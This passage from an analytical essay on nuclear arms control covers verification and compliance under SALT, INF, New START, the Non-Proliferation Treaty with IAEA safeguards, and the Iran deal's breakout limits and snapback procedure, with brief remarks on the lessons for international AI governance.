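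Better satellites explain why the Americans dropped their demand for inspections, but the Soviet force had also grown. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a much smaller force, while by 1972 it had more silos than the United States. This growth probably did as much as the satellites to make a freeze acceptable to Moscow.

SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't stop either country from putting several warheads on one missile. Both were learning to do this, and warhead numbers kept rising through the 1970s while launcher numbers stayed under their ceilings. The Washington treaty had similarly moved naval competition from battleships to cruisers.

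### Letting inspectors in

Counting silos could not verify limits on missiles carried by trucks. The Soviet SS-20 and the American ground-launched missiles in Europe were small, and their crews could move them at night. In talks on these intermediate-range forces (INF) between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they believed the inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American radar, stealth technology and industrial processes.

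A second round began in 1985, and the Americans asked for less. They proposed intrusive inspections of a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that this system could miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders concluded their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders thought inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power.

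The two governments signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. American inspectors watched the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, in Utah. A total ban needs closer monitoring than a high ceiling, but it also makes evidence easier to interpret, since a single confirmed missile proves a violation.

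Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with the West, so this pair of cases is not a clean test either. Still, the negotiators were arguing about inspections at the very end, after they had settled the limits. A general wish for agreement evidently had not removed the trade-off between transparency and security, and the negotiators still had to design around it.

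### One inspection under New START

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was the first treaty to make major cuts in both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. START I counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites could not see. The parties exchanged full data on their forces every six months and notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. Each missile had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, that let the other side track it from factory to scrapping. Some researchers would apply the same idea to AI chips.

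An American inspection of a Russian missile base went roughly as follows. Washington gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people was coming. The team named the base only after landing at an agreed airport, and the base then had to stop moving missiles. When the inspectors arrived, the hosts gave them a list showing how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front section so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could first cover each warhead, which hid its shape but not its presence. If the hosts said that an object was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The team then compared its count with the list.

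The Russians did not know in advance which missile the Americans would choose to check, so they had to keep the whole list accurate. Each side could make ten checks a year at bases with deployed weapons, and eight more at places that held only non-deployed ones. Suppose the Russians had put one extra warhead on a tenth of their deployed missiles. A single random check would have had a 10% chance of finding one, a year of ten checks a 65% chance, and three years of checks about 96%. Slow detection was acceptable because small-scale cheating would have achieved little. Russia had about 470 deployed missiles in 2022, so the extra warheads in this example would have totaled 47, or 3% of the permitted total.

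The United States and Russia inspected each other under New START, whereas a neutral agency conducts inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the visits stopped in 2020.

### Answering a breach

The first serious test of reciprocity came in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviets said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space.

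Many Americans wanted to leave the treaty, but the United States stayed in and negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was still open, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. To apply pressure, it announced in 1988 that it would not conclude a START agreement until the Soviets had dealt with the radar. The following year, the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

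The Soviet Union returned to compliance after the United States withheld a future agreement that Moscow wanted. The United States did not build a forbidden radar of its own or suspend the treaty. The Soviets had a strong reason to keep the ABM Treaty, because it restricted President Reagan's planned missile defences. The United States also had plenty of time, because the Soviet radar was years from working and a single radar without interceptors would not have protected the country anyway. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying at the time.

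The INF dispute ended differently. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at ranges the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence it was reluctant to publish. American officials later explained that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and at short range from a mobile one, so neither test looked like a violation on its own.

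American officials said that Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by early 2019. In February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own almost at once. The treaty ended on 2 August, and within three weeks the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

Here the threat to respond in kind did not restore compliance, probably because neither government valued the other's restraint enough. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unbalanced. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries were acquiring missiles that only Russia and the United States had to give up. Some American officials wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter China's. A threat to end an agreement has little force against a violator that would be content to see it end. Egel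 and Vaynman observe that withdrawal also removes whatever limits and information the treaty was still providing.

Russia openly stopped cooperating under New START. The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The Biden administration responded by first withholding its own six-monthly data, then stopping most notifications and the sharing of missile-test data. It promised to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

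This response was reciprocal and proportionate to the breach. It left the limits in place but didn't bring the inspectors back. Russia's complaint was about Ukraine, which no adjustment under the treaty could settle, and Russia probably lost less from the withheld data than the Americans did, because Congress and the press publish so much about American forces. Both sides may still have been observing the limits, but the treaty no longer gave them a way to show it. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number.

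### Since New START expired

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned the offer down. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says instead that Washington never formally answered, which he thinks offended the Russians more than a flat refusal would have.

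When New START expired, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no agreed caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Any such deal had achieved little by the time the six months ended in August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington wanted an improved agreement that included China and had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

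In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. Their statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. As of early December 2026, New START has no replacement. Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does, but there are no inspections or data exchanges to check either country.

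As a modest substitute, Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each make a political pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540 in the last figures they exchanged, from September 2022. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it loads every silo it has built, so no country would have to dismantle any. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, so the pledge would not need inspectors. Each country would only have to state which weapons it was counting.

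The proposal would return to the method of 1972, with the same weakness. Lewis acknowledges that it would not limit warheads, so China could continue to close the gap with the other two, and the Americans and Russians could load more warheads onto missiles they already have. It would mostly forbid things the three countries have not yet done, which was Hall's complaint about the naval treaty of 1936. But Lewis aims to gain time. Governments plan their forces many years ahead, and a planned increase is hard to stop. A ceiling above everyone's present numbers is also much easier to accept than one that requires cuts.

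### Can treaties bind rivals who do not want stability?

Trachtenberg would expect little even from this, because he regards the Russian and Chinese buildups as a way to overturn the existing order. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when it is needed least. America could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France, but does not need one. Trachtenberg objects to negotiating in the belief that adversaries share American goals, though not to talking with them.

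His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that if both countries went without defences, the Soviets would see no need for a larger offensive force. But the greatest Soviet buildup of missiles able to strike American forces came after the treaty. He also points to the long record of violations. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Overselling and Underperforming* adds that the agreements did not reduce military spending, and that presidents seeking Senate support often argued that the agreements required full funding for new weapons.

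The point about spending is well founded, and supporters of arms control make it too. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington's complaint in 1972 that the administration was using SALT to push Congress into "heavy additional arms expenditures". The American and Soviet stockpiles did fall, from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 each, but treaties account for only part of the decline. Both governments also withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons in the early 1990s without a treaty.

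The buildup after 1972 is weaker evidence for Trachtenberg's conclusion. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries added more. The Soviets did what the agreement allowed, so their buildup is stronger evidence about the agreement's design than about whether a better one could have restrained them.

Egel and Vaynman dispute the premise that rivals must share goals or trust each other to reach an agreement. They argue that each side need only believe that the other gains something from it. They cite the INF Treaty as an agreement reached in a tense period, and note that Washington and Moscow negotiated both it and START while earlier Soviet violations remained unresolved. The INF Treaty supports their argument less than they suggest, because talks failed during the worst years, from 1980 to 1983, and the treaty came only after a new Soviet leader had changed course. It does show that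 negotiations can start when relations are bad, and that the aims Trachtenberg treats as fixed can change within a few years.

Russia's actions in 2026 also fit Trachtenberg's account poorly. Russia offered to keep the old limits, and the United States let the offer lapse. Russia may have risked little by making the offer, since it did not include inspections, but a state determined to escape all restraint had no need to make it. In 2025 Trachtenberg quoted Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying that it was very difficult to imagine negotiations beginning. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Peskov was complaining that talks had not begun.

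The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) observes that China has less reason to accept a cap because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000, including retired weapons. Beijing has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition before the Shenzhen meeting, although Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt. A country can reject a cap because it is behind without rejecting stability. The Soviet Union turned down a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up. If China follows the same course, it may agree to limits only when its arsenal is much larger, and by then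 the American and Russian arsenals may have grown in response.

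## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The missile treaties limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few, so governments could still hope to stop an arms race before it began. That June the Americans offered to give up their bombs if every other country accepted international control of the technology.

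### Inspection first or disarmament first

The offer grew out of a report that a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department three months earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the group did not believe inspectors could police separate national programmes. The group proposed that a United Nations agency control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread these plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, no country would start far ahead of the others. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

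Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made the plan tougher. He told delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to block it. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage.

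Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. A committee under the Security Council would then check compliance, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

Under either plan, one side had to give up its main advantage first and trust the other to follow. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's survey would have removed both, and the Americans could then have abandoned the plan and kept their bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone knew whether the Soviets were building their own. Overlapping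 stages might have reduced the risk, but as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the two sides also have to agree on how much each stage is worth.

The veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson at the State Department all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would not have made unwilling powers fight.

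In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved it, because by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. Others expected the American monopoly to last for many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

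### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970, was meant to stop more countries from getting them. The treaty's text, on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

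The five recognized nuclear-weapon states promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

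The treaty's terms are unequal. It does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections, and each of them can block an amendment. The other members had one important source of leverage, because the treaty was set to last only 25 years unless members extended it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five fail to disarm.

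Reciprocity between the five nuclear-weapon states and the other members is therefore weak. If a non-nuclear member cheats, the five have no restraint they can end in response, and if the five keep their arsenals, most other members still gain little by building bombs. Reciprocity works better between neighbours. A country that fears a nuclear rival next door has good reason to forgo nuclear weapons as long as the rival does too, and inspections help convince each that the other is complying. The treaty includes a mild sanction, since members may not supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the resulting material is under safeguards.

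### How the inspection schedule works

The IAEA dates from 1957, and several proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on it. Its inspectors mostly track nuclear material instead of looking for bombs, because the material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium with a high share of uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%.

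A country first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that holds it. The plant's operator then keeps accounts in which the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors compare these accounts with the country's reports, count containers and measure a sample of them. They use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), these safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

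A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the detection targets come from the 2001 edition.

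| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
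| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The third column gives an estimate of how long other governments would have to respond, and the fourth gives an inspection schedule based on that estimate. An annual check may be enough for fresh fuel at an ordinary power station, because a state that took the fuel would still have to enrich it. Used fuel needs a check about every three months, since a state could extract the plutonium in that time. A store of separated plutonium needs one every month.

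Even monthly inspections may come too late for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb components within ten days, weeks before the next visit. The estimates are deliberately cautious, because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time needed to assemble the bomb. But they also allow no time for a response, and governments can take months to agree on sanctions. The inspection schedule therefore gives useful warning about reactor fuel but much less about material that is nearly ready for a bomb. This is a large part of why plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium cause more alarm than reactors.

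Inspectors also have to decide how much to check on each visit. Suppose an operator stores 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, then diverts 8 kg by replacing four cans with dummies. An inspector who tests 11 cans at random has about a 20% chance of finding a dummy, and one who tests 87 has about a 90% chance. The 2001 glossary gives 20% and 90% as the IAEA's "low" and "high" detection probabilities.

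Liquids and powders are harder to account for than cans, because they have to be measured and every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, it could lose 50 kg, or six significant quantities, without the loss standing out from ordinary error. Inspectors could raise the alarm over smaller discrepancies, but they would then falsely accuse operators more often. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

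Inspectors who find a violation report it to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer it to the Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the agency itself cannot punish anyone. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto either. The treaty system resembles Gromyko's plan more than Baruch's in allowing this veto.

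### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared and found all of it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, the same complex the inspectors visited. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council sent inspectors with far wider powers, and they uncovered the programme. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and that American intelligence had also missed the programme's extent.

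The accounting had worked as designed, but it could only show that Iraq's declaration was correct, not that it was complete, so more frequent visits to the declared stores would not have helped. In 1993 the IAEA began to design stronger measures, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which can reveal past work even after an operator has cleared out the building.

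Under the protocol, inspectors now assess a country's nuclear activity as a whole and consider how it could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, including through undeclared plants. If they find no sign of diversion or secret nuclear work, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect declared sites less often, which gives states some reason to accept the protocol's wider access.

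The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it. It was in force in 144 states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA. Even where it is in force, inspectors need time and cooperation to rule out hidden nuclear work. In 2024, the IAEA had both comprehensive safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols with 137 states, but it concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion".

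### Iraq's fear of espionage

After 1991 the inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but its leaders obstructed them for years. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Investigators learned after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would also have shown how his guards protected him. The office that concealed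 the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites tied to his security.

Iraq is an unusually clear case of the transparency-security trade-off, because it had nothing left to hide but still could not safely prove it. In theory, a neutral inspector avoids the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman say this works only if both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out. The commission that searched Iraq in the 1990s used experts lent by governments. Its 1999 replacement employed its staff directly, which made them less dependent on their home governments.

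The United States had some reason to suspect Iraq, which had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. American analysts had seen Iraq conceal so much that the absence of evidence no longer reassured them, and in 2002 they concluded, mostly by assumption, that its weapons programmes continued.

Coe and Vaynman argue, probably too confidently, that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into the palaces. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. A few months of access could not make up for a decade of concealment, and many in Washington wanted Saddam gone regardless. Inspections can reassure a government that would accept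 a good result, but they do little once it has decided to act.

### North Korea's exit

In North Korea, inspectors detected the violation early. The country had joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

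North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it was due to take effect, and began to negotiate. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor them. In return, it was to receive fuel oil from the United States and two power reactors built by an international consortium. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of its original notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

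Article X allows a member to leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized that member's supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the drafters took most of this wording from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The drafters added a requirement that a departing state also notify the Security Council and explain which events it means. This gives the Council a chance to respond, but the state still decides whether its reasons are good enough.

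The treaty's withdrawal clause requires only three months' notice. The IAEA's estimates imply that a well-prepared state that waited until its notice expired could turn used reactor fuel into bomb components in another one to three months, giving the other members four to six months' warning. By comparison, the Washington naval treaty required two years' notice, and a battleship took about four more years to build. A state can also spend years lawfully acquiring nuclear plants under Article IV and then leave the treaty with the skills and materials it needs for a bomb.

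A longer notice period alone would not have stopped North Korea, because other governments had known about its plutonium for a decade and lacked a response they were willing to use. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed huge numbers of people. China was reluctant to put severe pressure on its neighbour. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not punish the withdrawal and imposed broad sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a later deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to the country among the agency's aims.

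### How much the treaty restrained states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. The treaty recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The treaty may not be the cause of this apparently good record, because countries that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Its members might have gone without nuclear weapons anyway.

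Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the treaty's effect from this kind of selection. They estimated each country's general willingness to join agreements from its record with other treaties, and controlled for it. Countries that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The method improves on a simple comparison of members and outsiders, but a general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect measure of whether a government wants nuclear weapons. Some states joined because they had already decided against them. South Africa, for example, dismantled its six bombs before signing in 1991. Such cases make membership correlate with restraint even if the treaty did not cause it.

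Others give more credit to alliances and threats. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was planning to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It dropped the purchase in 1976, after the United States called their alliance into question. Taiwan joined the treaty in 1970 but did research towards a nuclear weapon until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Neither the treaty nor the inspections had been enough to end these programmes.

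These cases are strong evidence that American pressure mattered, but they come from the small group of states that were close to trying. Most members never began a programme, so no ally had to threaten them. Pressure also works better with the treaty in place. Without it, Taiwan's research would have broken no promise, and Washington would have had to explain why Taiwan could not do what five other governments had done. Most plausibly, alliances and threats stopped several of the most determined states, while the treaty did more to keep others from starting, by assuring them that their neighbours were not starting either. The statistics cannot show how many states belong in each group.

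### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third in a row to fail to produce one. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites had been removed. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

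Delegates could not even agree on procedure. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked a separate decision on improving the review process. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that China's delegate argued members could not pick out one part of a package.

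The failure to agree on a final statement did not suspend any inspection or release any member from its obligations. The statement would also have committed the nuclear-weapon states to little. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The first version called for a successor to New START, but the last called only for "constructive dialogue". A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also dropped, apparently because Russia objected.

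The dispute over Iran is more troubling for the inspection system. Many members wanted the conference to criticize Iran for breaking its safeguards agreement, and inspections will not deter violations if members ignore them. But Iran could point out that two nuclear-armed states had attacked plants under IAEA safeguards. If other governments conclude that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose its targets and gives no protection from attack, they will have less reason to accept the Additional Protocol or any wider access.

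## The Iran nuclear deal and the automatic return of sanctions

Iran's dispute with the IAEA's inspectors began in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that the government had not declared. In 2006 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. American and European measures against Iranian banks and oil did more damage, but Iran kept adding centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and had about 19,000 by 2015.

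In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran promised to limit enrichment and admit more inspectors, and the other governments promised to lift their nuclear-related sanctions and keep them lifted. Each side had good reason to doubt the other. Iran had hidden nuclear work before. The American promise came from a president with eighteen months left in office, and in March 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that his successor could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". The negotiators went to great lengths to address the doubts about Iran, but did much less to address those about the United States.

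### A year's warning

The Obama administration built its demands around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, officials put this at two or three months. They wanted about a year, so that inspectors could notice a breakout and governments could respond with sanctions or, if those failed, by force. In effect, the two sides were negotiating how long governments would have to respond. The text of the deal, which sets out the main limits, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015).

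| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,500 a year. The rough calculation below shows how much breakout time depends on the starting material. It assumes that a bomb needs 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235.

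| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 150 kg | 290 units | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 60 units | 5 days |

(The leftover uranium in each row is as rich as the starting material in the row above, or 0.3% in the first row. The times leave out any delay in rearranging the machines.)

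Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 99%. This is why the deal limited Iran's stockpile as well as its centrifuges. The permitted 300 kg of gas contained about 200 kg of uranium, a quarter of what a bomb would need at that level, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Producing enough 90% uranium for a bomb would have taken about 4,400 units of enrichment work in total, or just under a year. Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 centrifuges running, so by the same calculation it would have needed about two months.

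Breakout time covers only known plants, and Iran could have built a secret one. The deal therefore let the IAEA monitor the output of Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20, so that a secret plant would have needed both uranium and centrifuges that the IAEA had not counted. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

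### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

A year's warning is of little use if governments spend it arguing. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, so the negotiators agreed on snapback, a rule under which lifted sanctions return automatically unless a vote stops them. It worked in four steps:

1. A government that thought another was breaking the deal complained to a joint commission of all the participants. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board had up to 35 days to settle the matter, unless the participants agreed to take longer.
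2. If the complaint remained unresolved, that government could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If no such resolution passed, six earlier UN resolutions against Iran applied again at the end of the thirtieth day.

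Permanent members can normally use their veto to block sanctions, but under the deal the vote was on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. The United States, Britain or France could each make a complaint and then veto the resolution that would have dismissed it. Russia and China could not stop this, though they had accepted the arrangement for only ten years. The threat was credible because no country had to assemble a coalition to carry it out. The procedure took about 65 days, well within the one-year breakout time under the deal but barely within the old one.

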